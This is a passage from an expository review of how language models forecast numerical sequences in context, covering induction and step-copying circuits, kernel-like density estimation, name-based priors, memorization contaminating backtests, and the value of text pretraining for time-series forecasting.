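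All these networks except the 340-million-parameter model were trained on the same task they were tested on. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tested a large model trained on text, giving Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a 4 × 4 grid of words. Such a walk is a Markov chain with 16 states. The model gradually learned to predict words that were neighbours on the grid. Removing its 32 strongest induction heads greatly lowered its accuracy, while removing 32 random heads had little effect. Even without those induction heads, accuracy kept rising as the walk went on, so either weaker induction heads or some other mechanism was still learning from the context.

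### Smoothing over nearby numbers

Words on a grid either match or don't, but measurements can be close to each other, so seeing 45 should also make 44 more likely. In *Density Estimation with LLMs*, Liu and colleagues tested this on three sizes of LLaMA-2, two of Gemma, and Mistral 7B, all trained on text. They prompted each model with up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn independently from one distribution, so the order carried no information and the only thing to learn was the distribution's shape. Estimating this distribution is a step toward forecasting, because predicting a continuous Markov process requires a similar estimate for every possible current value.

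After each number, Liu and colleagues read off the model's probabilities for all 100 possible next numbers. The predictions started out nearly uniform and moved towards the true distribution. To compare them, they used the Hellinger distance, whose square is

H² = ½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))².

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Every prediction was then plotted as a point on a plane, so that distances between points approximated the Hellinger distances between predictions. For the main test distributions, two dimensions captured about 90% of the variation. Each model's predictions traced a path on the plane, and the paths of LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral were very similar, although different companies had trained them.

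The paths ran between those of two textbook methods. The first, a Bayesian histogram, starts with a count of one in each of the 100 bins and adds the data. After 42, 45 and 61, each of those numbers has probability 2/103 and every other number has 1/103, so 44 is no likelier than 80. The second, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on every observed number and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

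Here X₁ to Xₙ are the observed numbers, K is the shape of the bump (the kernel), usually a bell curve, and h is its width, or bandwidth. With a bell curve and h = 5, the number 44 gets a probability of about 5% even though it has not appeared, and 80 gets about 0.002%. The bumps can become narrower as data accumulate. In the standard theory, h shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so halving the width takes 32 times as much data.

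LLaMA-2 showed one habit typical of kernel methods. When the true distribution was flat over a wide range, its predictions first came close to a bell curve, lingered there and only later flattened out. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to imitate the model with a kernel whose shape could vary:

K(u) = b exp(−|bu|^s) / (2Γ(1 + 1/s)).

The gamma function Γ makes the total area one, and b keeps the variance at one. The kernel is a bell curve when s = 2 and has a sharp point and longer tails when s = 1. As s grows, it approaches a flat block. At each context length, they chose the h and s that brought the kernel estimate closest to the model's prediction.

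The imitation followed LLaMA-2's path closely. In the main example, which used LLaMA-2 13B on a narrow bell curve, the fitted bandwidth shrank much faster than n^(−1/5), and s rose from about 0.1 to about 1. A kernel with s = 0.1 is an extremely sharp spike with long tails. Early in the list, then, the model's predictions looked more like exact repetition of earlier numbers, with the remaining probability spread widely, than like ordinary smoothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason for the odd kernels is that the classical theory minimises squared error, whereas language models are trained on the probability they give to the correct token.

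A sufficiently flexible formula can imitate anything, so Liu and colleagues also fitted theirs to the two textbook methods. It recovered the ordinary kernel estimator, as it should, but failed on the Bayesian histogram. There the fitted width stayed constant, the shape parameter went to nearly zero, both were very uncertain, and the imitation's path lay far from the real one. The good fit to LLaMA-2 is therefore informative. However, the formula's two parameters are fitted separately at each context length, which gives up to 400 fitted values for a path of 200 steps, and the formula does not predict how they will change. The shape parameter also became increasingly uncertain after about 20 numbers.

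LLaMA-2 was also not an especially good estimator. A Gaussian kernel estimate, with its width set from the spread of the data by a common rule of thumb, converged to the true distribution at least as fast as LLaMA-2 13B did.

### The dispersive induction head

Liu and colleagues propose that a "dispersive induction head" produces this behaviour. An ordinary induction head makes an exact token more likely, while a dispersive one would also raise the probability of similar tokens, with a kernel defining similarity. As the context grew, each observation would influence dissimilar tokens less, just as the fitted bandwidth shrinks.

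This hypothesis about the model's internals is based only on its outputs. Liu and colleagues did not identify any such head, and they present the idea as a direction for future work. Many arrangements of heads and layers could give the same probabilities. The smoothing could also happen outside attention, in the final step that turns the network's vector into token probabilities, if that step gives neighbouring numbers similar scores.

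Nobody appears to have found a dispersive head since. *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (2025) cites the kernel account but focuses on what transformers can do in theory. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) looks inside a language model as it continues number sequences, but it traces the step from one number to the next.

The circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues found is the closest mechanism to the kernel in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but it pools over contexts, using earlier moments that resemble the present one, whereas the kernel spreads probability over outcomes. Forecasting a noisy continuous series well requires both. The circuit also measures resemblance by counting identical tokens, which works poorly for measurements when each digit is its own token.

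### Is a good estimate of the transitions a model of the process?

For a Markov chain with a few states, there is a strong case that counting transitions is a way of modeling the process. The transition matrix determines how the chain evolves, so any probability about its future can be calculated from the matrix and the current state. The estimates for the weather record imply that a dry day has a 60% chance of being followed by another dry day two days later, and that 40% of days will be wet in the long run. Neither figure is copied from the record. With enough data the estimates converge on the true probabilities, and on Edelman and colleagues' task no method could do better than this kind of counting. The argument extends to continuous values, where a transfer operator replaces the matrix. If each value of the logistic map is plotted against the next, a smooth curve through the points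 comes close to the map's rule.

Smoothing can forecast poorly outside the range of past values. On its attractor at r = 3.9, the logistic map never goes below about 0.095. If something pushes the value down to 0.05, the equation gives 3.9 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.185, for the next value. A smoother has to rely on the nearest values in its history. In the ten-value list from earlier, the nearest is 0.095, which led to 0.335, and the next nearest led to 0.475, so a narrow kernel would forecast at least 0.335. The difference between smoothing and using the equation is even sharper when the growth rate r changes. Someone who knows the form of the equation can recover the new r from one transition (if 0.5 leads to 0.875, r is 3.5), but a table of past transitions has to be rebuilt from new data because every entry is out of date.

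Even within the range of the data, the last few observations may not reveal what comes next if the sequence depends on a hidden state. Akyürek and colleagues found that their n-gram head matched recent letters and did not track the automaton's hidden state. They also measured how far the predictions of a 12-layer transformer were from those of other methods over the first 100 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.21 from a model that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last two letters, 0.31 from an algorithm that estimates the hidden machine, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. Some distance from the true probabilities is unavoidable after so few tokens, so the comparison with the estimation algorithm is more informative. Yet probes could tell whether two moments shared a hidden state better from the transformer's activations than from those of other network types,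 so the transformer encoded information about the hidden state, though it may not have used it.

Larger models trained on text are harder to classify. Dai, Gao and colleagues (*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026) gave 12 of them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 processes with four hidden states. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched those predictions in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out explicit estimation of the process's parameters because it did well on short contexts where the language models were still improving gradually. The spectral method, one of the candidates they kept, counts single observations, pairs and triples, then combines the counts into a running estimate of the hidden state. Using statistics and modeling the process are therefore not always clearly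 distinct.

The Markov chain experiments don't show that transformers can only count, because in most of them each row of the transition matrix was drawn separately. One row therefore held no information about another, and there was no deeper rule to find. The logistic map does have a deeper rule, but the list alone cannot establish that the rule holds at 0.05. Infinitely many curves match the parabola from 0.095 to 0.975 and differ from it below 0.095. Anyone who answers 0.185 is assuming that simple formulas continue, and a model would have to get that assumption from training.

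## Copying the size of a step instead of a value

Copying and smoothing both struggle when no earlier value resembles the latest one, but a list can have a clear pattern even then. Here is an example, shortened where the dots are:

403, 405, 400, …, 411, 417, 409, …, 416, 436, 438, 433, …, 444, 450

From 436 onwards, the list repeats its beginning with 33 added to every number. No number occurs twice, so an ordinary induction head has nothing to match. The steps from each number to the next, called first differences, do repeat, and a forecaster can use them:

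1. The latest step, from 444 to 450, is +6.
2. The same step occurred earlier, from 411 to 417.
3. After 417 came 409, a step of −8.
4. Adding −8 to 450 gives 442.

This method is hard to classify as either copying or modeling. Like context parroting, it finds the −8 by matching an earlier stretch and repeating what followed. But its forecast is a number that the list does not contain, and the method would work equally well if the pattern restarted at 700. Predicting correctly from values never seen before is supposed to distinguish dynamical inference from copying.

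### The test on Llama 3.1 8B

The example comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026), which tested a text-trained model on 10,000 such lists. Each step was between 1 and 9, up or down, but the jump to the shifted copy could be larger (it is 20 in the example). No step occurred twice before the copy began, so the latest step matched only one earlier step. The model received 29 numbers and predicted the 30th.

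Its mean absolute error was 4.27, and its R-squared was 0.9958. R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the correct answers, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing their average. The researchers describe these results as strong performance.

They do not compare the model with a simple forecast, so the comparison here is a separate calculation based on their description of the data. A last-value forecast is wrong by the size of the next step. If all sizes from 1 to 9 are equally likely, its mean error is 5, so the model's 4.27 is only about 15% lower. The mean squared step is about 31.7. If the correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, their variance is about 83,300, which gives the last-value forecast an R-squared of 0.9996, higher than the model's. The last-value forecast would still score higher unless the answers had a standard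 deviation below about 87, compared with 289 for an even spread.

The high R-squared is therefore weak evidence of whether the model found the pattern, and we can't tell from the two scores how often it was exactly right. With evenly spread answers, a model would get both scores if it were right 95% of the time and off by about 80 otherwise, and roughly the same scores if it were nearly always off by 3 and very occasionally off by 300. The share of exact answers would have been more informative, but the evidence for step-copying has to come from what happens inside the model.

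### Reading the step from the model's activations

Probing means training a simple predictor to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. Chowdhury and colleagues fitted linear regressions to activations from 4,500 lists and tested them on another 500. At the position of 409, a probe could estimate the step of −8 with an R-squared above 0.8 from about layer 7 of the model's 32. A probe at the position of the final number, 450, could not estimate that step at all, so the information was stored at a particular position.

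The model also stored the step size before the context showed that the steps would repeat. Each token in Llama can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing after 409 can affect the activations there. The model apparently routinely records how each number relates to the one before it.

It is less certain that the model had already done the subtraction. If a linear probe can read both 409 and 417 from the activations at 409, the probe can do the subtraction itself. More generally, a successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it.

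### Moving a step into a flat list

Activation patching tests whether activations affect the output. Researchers save some of a model's activations on one prompt and insert them while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes as predicted, the inserted activations carry information that the model can use.

In this case, the second prompt was the number 100 repeated 29 times. The researchers inserted activations from one position of the stepped list at a time, at a chosen layer and all later ones. They also inserted the query vectors of the final comma, because nothing in a flat list would direct the model's attention to the right place. They then measured the change in the probability of 100 plus the correct step (a total of 92 in the example).

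That probability rose sharply for one position, which held 409, when the insertion started at about layer 14 or later. The model was in effect adding the retrieved −8 to 100. Starting at earlier layers did not work, which the researchers think is because information from the two lists became mixed.

This is good evidence that the model can add a stored step to a number from an unrelated list, but weaker evidence that it finds the right step unaided, since the inserted query vectors determined where it attended. To address this, a further test inserted the output of one attention head at a time and recorded where the influential heads had been attending in the stepped list. The five most important positions held 450, 436, 409, 444 and 417. Four of these are used in the hand calculation, and 436 is where the shifted copy begins.

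The researchers also swapped the keys at 409 and 417, so that attention meant for one would go to the other. If the keys alone decided which step the model used, it should have added the +6 stored at 417 and predicted 456. The swap made 456 more likely and 442 less likely, but 442 remained more likely than 456. The researchers conclude that the model relies more on the stored steps than on their positions. Alternatively, both positions may already have been about equally important, in which case the swap would redirect only some of the information.

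All these patching tests used 100 lists that the model had continued exactly right. They show that the mechanism exists in Llama 3.1 8B, but not how often the model uses it.

### Finding a shift from examples

Two earlier studies found similar mechanisms in tasks where the prompt contains separate examples instead of one continuous list. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five pairs of numbers, all with the same difference (from 1 to 30), and asked it to complete a sixth pair. The model was right 87% of the time. Three of its 1,024 attention heads, in layers 13 and 15, carried most of the information about the amount to add. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with their average output across all the amounts, accuracy fell to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three other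 important heads made almost no difference.

Each of the five pairs contributed its own gap to the signal, even when the gaps differed. When the gaps were the same, later pairs tended to correct errors in the signal from earlier ones. So the model was combining several estimates of the step size, which is closer to in-context statistics than to copying one match.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. A model that picks up the pattern should answer 3+3 with 7. After 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition on every test. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The six heads attend to earlier answers much as induction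 heads do, but they pass on "add one" instead of a particular number. They are a concrete case of what Olsson and colleagues suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that induction heads might do more than copy literally.

### Adding the step

Retrieving −8 is useful only if the model can add it to 450. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the first-difference study. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers confirmed this by moving activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, which made the model output numbers such as 14.

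The amount to add reaches the final position at layer 15, and layer 18 computes the sum, mostly with 28 neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups that each track the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A cycle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. Fu and colleagues found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of several kinds of language model, so this way of encoding numbers is not unique to Llama.

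Retrieval starts at about layer 14 and addition happens at layer 18, which fits the first-difference study well. The same 28 neurons may therefore add the copied step in a list, but neither study tested this.

Researchers disagree about whether such addition amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models including Llama3-8B rely on a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron makes all answers between 150 and 180 more likely, others respond to different patterns in the numbers, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports similarly unrelated heuristics in the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The 28 neurons look more organised, since each group computes one part of the sum, but they also combine many partial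 answers. On either account, a model that copies a step from the context adds it using arithmetic learned during training.

### Familiar sequences and differences between models

A model may continue a list like 1, 2, 3, 4 without retrieving a step. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found attention heads that turn an item into the next one in a familiar order, such as Monday into Tuesday. The same heads work on numbers, days and months. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) likewise identified shared circuits for numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters). The model learns the order of the days in training, so these circuits are partly a learned prior and would not supply a step of −8.

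Even for familiar sequences, the important heads differ between models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. All three continued sequences of numbers, days and months correctly 76% to 81% of the time. Xu removed the five heads in each model whose attention looked most like that of a successor head. In OLMoE, this lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while removing its previous-token heads lowered it by 58. In OLMo, removing the five successor-like heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered it by 58 points on average.

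An attention pattern is therefore poor evidence of what a head does, and a circuit in one model may be missing from another. The first-difference result comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, so it may not hold for others.

### Which series can step-copying extend?

Weather forecasters have long used both kinds of copying, under the name of analog forecasting. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, derived approximate errors for each. Suppose a rule f turns the current value x into the next one, and the closest earlier value is a. Then, for a small gap a − x,

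error from copying the value ≈ f′(x) · (a − x)

error from copying the step ≈ (f′(x) − 1) · (a − x),

where f′(x) is the slope of the rule at x. If the slope is 1 everywhere, the step does not depend on the level of the series, and copying it gives no error however far away the match is. The shifted lists are like this, and so is a seasonal pattern on top of a steady trend. More generally, copying the step is better when the slope is above ½. In the logistic map, the slope at 0.973 is about −3.7, so copying the step multiplies the gap by 4.7 and does worse than copying the value.

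Platzer and colleagues also studied a method that estimates the slope from the data by fitting a straight line through several matches. The table shows all three methods applied to the logistic map at 0.05, below the range of its attractor, using the ten-value list from earlier.

| Method | Calculation | Forecast after 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the value | 0.095 led to 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Copy the step | 0.05 + 0.240 | 0.290 |
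| Fit a line to two matches | slope of about 3.0 | 0.201 |
| Use the equation | 3.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.185 |

The forecast improves as the method takes more of the rule's local shape from the data, and there is no obvious point where copying ends and modeling begins.

Because a forecaster that copies steps can leave the observed range, it can predict 103% for a quantity that stops at 100%, which a forecaster that copies values can never do. Copying steps also fails on exponential growth. The steps in 2, 4, 8, 16 are 2, 4 and 8, and the next step, 16, has not occurred. Copying the differences between steps fails too, because they also double. The forecaster would have to copy ratios instead.

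Steps that apply only under certain conditions are difficult for real models as well. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 9B examples of addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 is written 43 instead of 41. Ordinary addition gives the right digits unless the last digits of the two numbers add up to 8 or more, in which case the answer needs adjusting. After 32 examples, the model made the correct adjustment in only about 15% of the cases that needed one, and it adjusted the answer in 7% of the cases that didn't.

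## What the model already expects before it sees the data

A learned prior is what a model expects of a series because of its training, before the numbers in the context influence it. Gemma-2's errors in base 8 may come from such a prior, since nearly every sum in its training text is in base 10. Thirty-two examples in the prompt did not outweigh it.

The US unemployment rate was 3.5% in February 2020 and 4.4% in March. A model asked for the April figure could draw on three kinds of prior. The first is general expectations about numbers, which apply even to an unlabelled list. Values tend to change smoothly, cluster around a central value and are round more often than chance would predict, which might suggest something near 5. The second is knowledge about the subject, which the model can use if the list has a label such as "unemployment rate, %". The rate rarely moves by more than a few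 tenths of a point in a month, which might suggest 4.5. The third is memory of the series itself. A model trained on later text may have memorized the true figure, 14.8%.

The evidence on models' general expectations is limited. In the density experiments, LLaMA-2 started from a nearly uniform distribution, and its early bell curves could reflect either a bias toward that shape or ordinary smoothing. The effects of names and memorized figures are easier to study because a researcher can remove a name or ask the model for a figure directly.

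### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining a prior with data. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the level of a series is a bell curve with mean 50, and each observation scatters around the true level. After n observations, the best estimate is

estimate = w × 50 + (1 − w) × (average of the observations),

w = noise variance / (noise variance + n × prior variance).

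If both variances are 100, w is 1/(n + 1). When the observations average 80, one observation gives an estimate of 65 and five give 75. A smaller prior variance means more confidence in the prior, so it takes more observations to move the estimate away from the prior mean.

| Observations | Estimate, prior variance 100 | Estimate, prior variance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 52.7 |
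| 5 | 75 | 60 |
| 20 | 78.6 | 70 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 77.3 |

The list 2, 4, 8 fits doubling, which gives 16 next, and steps that grow by 2, which give 14. Since both rules fit perfectly, only the prior can favour one of them. If the next number turns out to be 14, doubling is ruled out, however common it is in text.

There is a general reason to expect something like this from a language model. Its training text comes from many sources with different regularities, and the best possible prediction averages over the sources h that might have produced the context:

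P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, h) × P(h | context),

where P(h | context) is proportional to P(h) × P(context | h). Training rewards predictions close to this average, whatever the network computes internally. The account therefore does not compete with copying. "This series repeats itself" can be one of the possible sources, and a model that gives it most of the weight will copy.

If models behave this way, names should help most when examples are few, and contradicting examples should gradually override a prior. The order of independent examples should not matter.

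### Naming and hiding the features

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, tested the first of these predictions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B without further training. They used three tables of real data: Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, medical insurance costs in the US, and the 2019 prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. Each prompt contained 0, 10, 30 or 100 solved examples with one to three features, and the model had to estimate the answer for a new case.

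One version kept the real feature names but replaced the answers in the examples with random numbers. Its predictions were the worst, and they got worse as examples were added, so the models were learning from the answers and not just from the subject and format. Another version kept the real answers but replaced the names with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output". Its predictions were more accurate than predicting the dataset's average every time, and more accurate than those the models made with the real names but no examples.

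Restoring the names improved predictions further. The gain was large with 10 examples and had mostly disappeared by 100, as the Bayesian account predicts. On the admissions data, the names made almost no difference. The models also did poorly on that data without examples, so they probably had little relevant knowledge for the names to trigger.

Newer models show the same pattern. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested one model from each of five developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B) on 20 tables from nine scientific fields, with extended reasoning switched off. With neither variable names nor examples, the median R-squared was −13.4, which means the squared errors were about 14 times the variance of the correct answers. Names alone raised it to −0.335, still worse than always guessing the average. Names added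 0.343 to R-squared when the models had five examples, but only 0.04 when they had 100.

Ma and colleagues also changed the names and values to find out what made the names useful. The table shows the results with five examples.

| Prompt | Gain in R-squared over hidden names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, each column multiplied by an undisclosed factor | 0.234 |
| Correct names attached to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
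| Names from an unrelated dataset | −0.063 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which quantity each column measured. Knowing the rough size of the values to expect helped less, and a general hint about the subject helped very little.

This kind of knowledge can replace a good deal of data. With five examples, the language models had a median R-squared of 0.346, compared with −0.081 for three strong conventional methods that learn only from the numbers. With 100 examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.865 and 0.846. The language models' advantage with few examples also appeared on all six datasets released after their training ended, so memorized data cannot fully explain it.

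### When the names and the numbers disagree

In real data, the input names and the examples usually support the same prediction, so it is hard to measure how much each contributes. Ma and colleagues separated them with 25 textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One formula gives the bending of a loaded rectangular beam. Doubling the beam's depth cuts the bending to an eighth, while doubling its width halves it. If depth and width are equal in every example, it is impossible to tell from the numbers which is which.

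Ma and colleagues then asked about beams with unequal depth and width. A prediction scored +1 if it followed the real formula and −1 if it followed the formula with depth and width exchanged. With the correct names, median scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across the types of formula. Swapping the names made the typical score negative, and neutral labels gave a median of 0, so the names alone determined which input the models treated as depth.

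For 12 of the formulas, Ma and colleagues next replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that followed the exchanged formula. When all five contradicted the real formula, the median score was −0.86 with neutral labels and −0.24 with the real names. A model that ignores the examples would score +1, so using the real names moved the median about a third of the way from −0.86 to +1.

In prompts with 20 examples, the names' influence fell towards zero as more examples contradicted them. Ma and colleagues compared this decline with a simple Bayesian rule in which each contradicting example multiplies the odds of the real formula by the same factor. They fitted the rule to cases with up to five contradicting examples and used it to predict cases with 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four of the five models, the names' predicted and observed influence correlated at between 0.87 and 0.997. These correlations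 are weak evidence for the rule, because any two steadily falling curves correlate strongly over four points. Better evidence is that in those four models a contradicting example had about the same effect with names as without, as it should if names change only the prior.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception. The names had almost no influence on it in the contradiction tests, and the Bayesian formula predicted its later scores badly. Yet names did improve its predictions on the 20 real tables. The names' influence also varied greatly between tasks. When the task was to predict soil strength, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. The Bayesian formula can accommodate such extremes because it has a separate fitted prior for each model and task, which also makes it hard to refute.

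The effect of example order is a clearer departure from Bayesian forecasting, because a Bayesian forecaster who knew that the examples were independent would ignore their order. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by their answers, accuracy fell, and it fell more with 100 examples than with 10. Ascending order raised the average prediction and descending order lowered it. The models may have continued the sorted answers as a trend, which is reasonable for a time series but makes predictions worse for a table of independent examples.

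### Memorized series

A model that has memorized a series doesn't need to forecast it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the values of named economic and market figures on given dates. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The table compares its mean absolute errors for dates from 1990 to September 2023 and from October 2023 to February 2025.

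| Figure | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500 close, from the date alone | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 close, with the two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% |

The size of the errors in the last row could be misleading on its own. Stock indices usually move little in a day, so repeating the previous close would probably do about as well as the model did after the cutoff. The direction of the change is more informative. Given the two previous closes, GPT-4o predicted the direction correctly on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it.

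Telling a model to ignore what it knows did not work in a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues. They instructed GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time after. For the few quarters after its real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. The instruction did not remove the figures from the model's parameters. Lower accuracy would not have shown that the instruction worked either, because a model can imitate a worse forecaster while still having access to the figures.

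Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising the data. GPT-4o identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call that Lopez-Lira and colleagues anonymised. Those calls contained a lot of text, but models may also recognise data from numbers alone. Nafar and colleagues suspected this had happened with some of their datasets, because adding unnamed features helped in ways that did not match how informative the features were, but they did not test it directly.

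*MemTrial* (2026) found a similar problem in models that divide money among types of asset. When given only a date, every model it tested could recall past returns, but hardly any returns from after the model's training cutoff. Even with the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards.

### Why old data cannot test a forecast

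A backtest scores a forecasting method on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. If the model has seen the outcomes in training, an accurate answer could come from skill, memory or both. The researcher wants to know what the same model would have predicted if its training had stopped at the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the model's actual answers cannot reveal this. A model that fails to recall a figure may still have stored it, since a different prompt might bring it out.

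Comparing accuracy before and after the training cutoff helps detect memorization, but *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that market conditions change too, so a drop in accuracy does not prove memorization on its own. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a finer test. It uses the model's probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to recall each outcome, then runs a regression to check whether the forecasts are more informative where recall is more likely.

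Memory matters less for some kinds of question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models on yes-or-no questions from a prediction market and found no sharp loss of accuracy at the cutoff. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. However, they used the same dividing dates for all the models, and Claude Opus 4.1 is the only one whose listed cutoff comes before all the later questions. Opus 4.1's score improved from 0.211 on the earlier questions to 0.183 on the later ones. The questions differed between the two periods, so this doesn't rule out recall, but Opus 4.1 showed no sign of the collapse that GPT-4o showed on index levels.

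Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a larger effect in a comparison of 15 models. Frontier models led smaller ones by 35.8% overall, but by only 8.9% on questions resolved after every model's cutoff. Much of their apparent forecasting advantage may therefore have come from better or more recent memory.

The safest test is to get forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting models' estimates of economic figures before the official release.

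### Does training on text help with numbers at all?

Apart from names and memorized values, training on text might teach a model something general about sequences that carries over to numbers. Researchers have mostly tested this on fine-tuned systems, which work differently from a prompted model. In these systems, a small network turns stretches of a series into vectors, a language model processes them, and a final layer converts the result into a forecast. Developers train the added parts on numerical series and often adjust some of the language model too.

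In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three forecasting systems built on language models, two on GPT-2 and one on LLaMA. They made three simpler versions of each by removing the language model or replacing it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, then retrained the rest. They compared errors on 13 datasets using two measures. At least one of the three simpler versions beat the LLaMA system, Time-LLM, in all 26 comparisons, and at least one beat the GPT-2 systems in 22 and 19. These counts somewhat overstate the simpler versions' advantage, because any of the three could win a comparison. By the published averages, Time-LLM with its language model removed and not replaced did better than the original in 16 comparisons, worse in nine and the same in one.

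Any benefit from the language model is small relative to the computation it requires. On weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions took about two minutes on average. Tan and colleagues also replaced the text-trained weights in one of the GPT-2 systems with random ones before fine-tuning, and its forecasts were as good or better in most cases.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* that small datasets cannot settle the question. They compared three copies of the GPT-2 architecture: one trained on text, one trained on a large collection of series, and one set up to pass its input through almost unchanged. They froze these networks and trained only the input and output layers on each small dataset. All three forecast about equally well, so the test could not detect even the benefit of training on series. This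 weakens Tan and colleagues' result as evidence about what language models can do, but not as practical advice for similar datasets.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the input and output layers on about 100 million samples and tested the systems on seven datasets held out from training. On one of them, hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the pass-through network had a squared error of 0.802 and the text-trained GPT-2 had 0.476. Replacing the text-trained network with one trained on series lowered the error to 0.427, and training every part together on series lowered it to 0.417. Text training helped, but a network of the same design could match the text-trained GPT-2 after training on roughly 15 to 50 million samples of series.

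Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reach a more favourable conclusion from 62 datasets totalling 8 billion observations. When they kept GPT-2 frozen, the text-trained version had a lower squared error than a version without a language model on 6 of 10 familiar datasets and 6 of 7 unfamiliar ones. It also beat a randomly initialised GPT-2 on all 17, but this is a weak test because a frozen random network mostly scrambles its input. When they trained the whole network, text-trained weights beat random ones on 12 of the 17. The benefit was greatest for series whose behaviour shifts over time.

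Some of this benefit may come from text descriptions of the data. Qiu and colleagues' systems also received the dataset's name, background information and summary statistics as text, and removing these descriptions made forecasts worse, especially on unfamiliar data. Only a text-trained model can make much use of such descriptions, so the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from a general skill with sequences. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and warns that a comparison is unfair if the encoder or the tuning changes along with the language model.

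A stronger language model does not reliably improve these systems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-2 with Llama 3 8B, a model about 60 times larger, increased the squared error on five of the seven datasets. Qiu and colleagues also found no consistent gain from the much newer Qwen-3.

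## Does accuracy that grows with context show that the rule was learned?

Prior knowledge helps most when the context is short. With a long list of unlabelled numbers, a model's accuracy depends mainly on the list, and it often keeps rising as the list grows. This steady improvement might be a sign that the model is working out the rule behind the numbers. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model's error falls as a power of the context length.
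2. A forecaster that is learning the rule behind a series improves in this way.
3. Therefore, the model is learning the rule.

A power law has the form error ≈ c × N^(−α), where N is the number of values in the context. Halving the error takes four times as much context if the exponent α is ½, and twice as much if α is 1.

Accuracy that grows with context shows that a model learned the rule only if forecasters that learn no rule improve differently. Whether they do is a question about copying and counting, and much of it can be answered mathematically.

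### The experiments behind the argument

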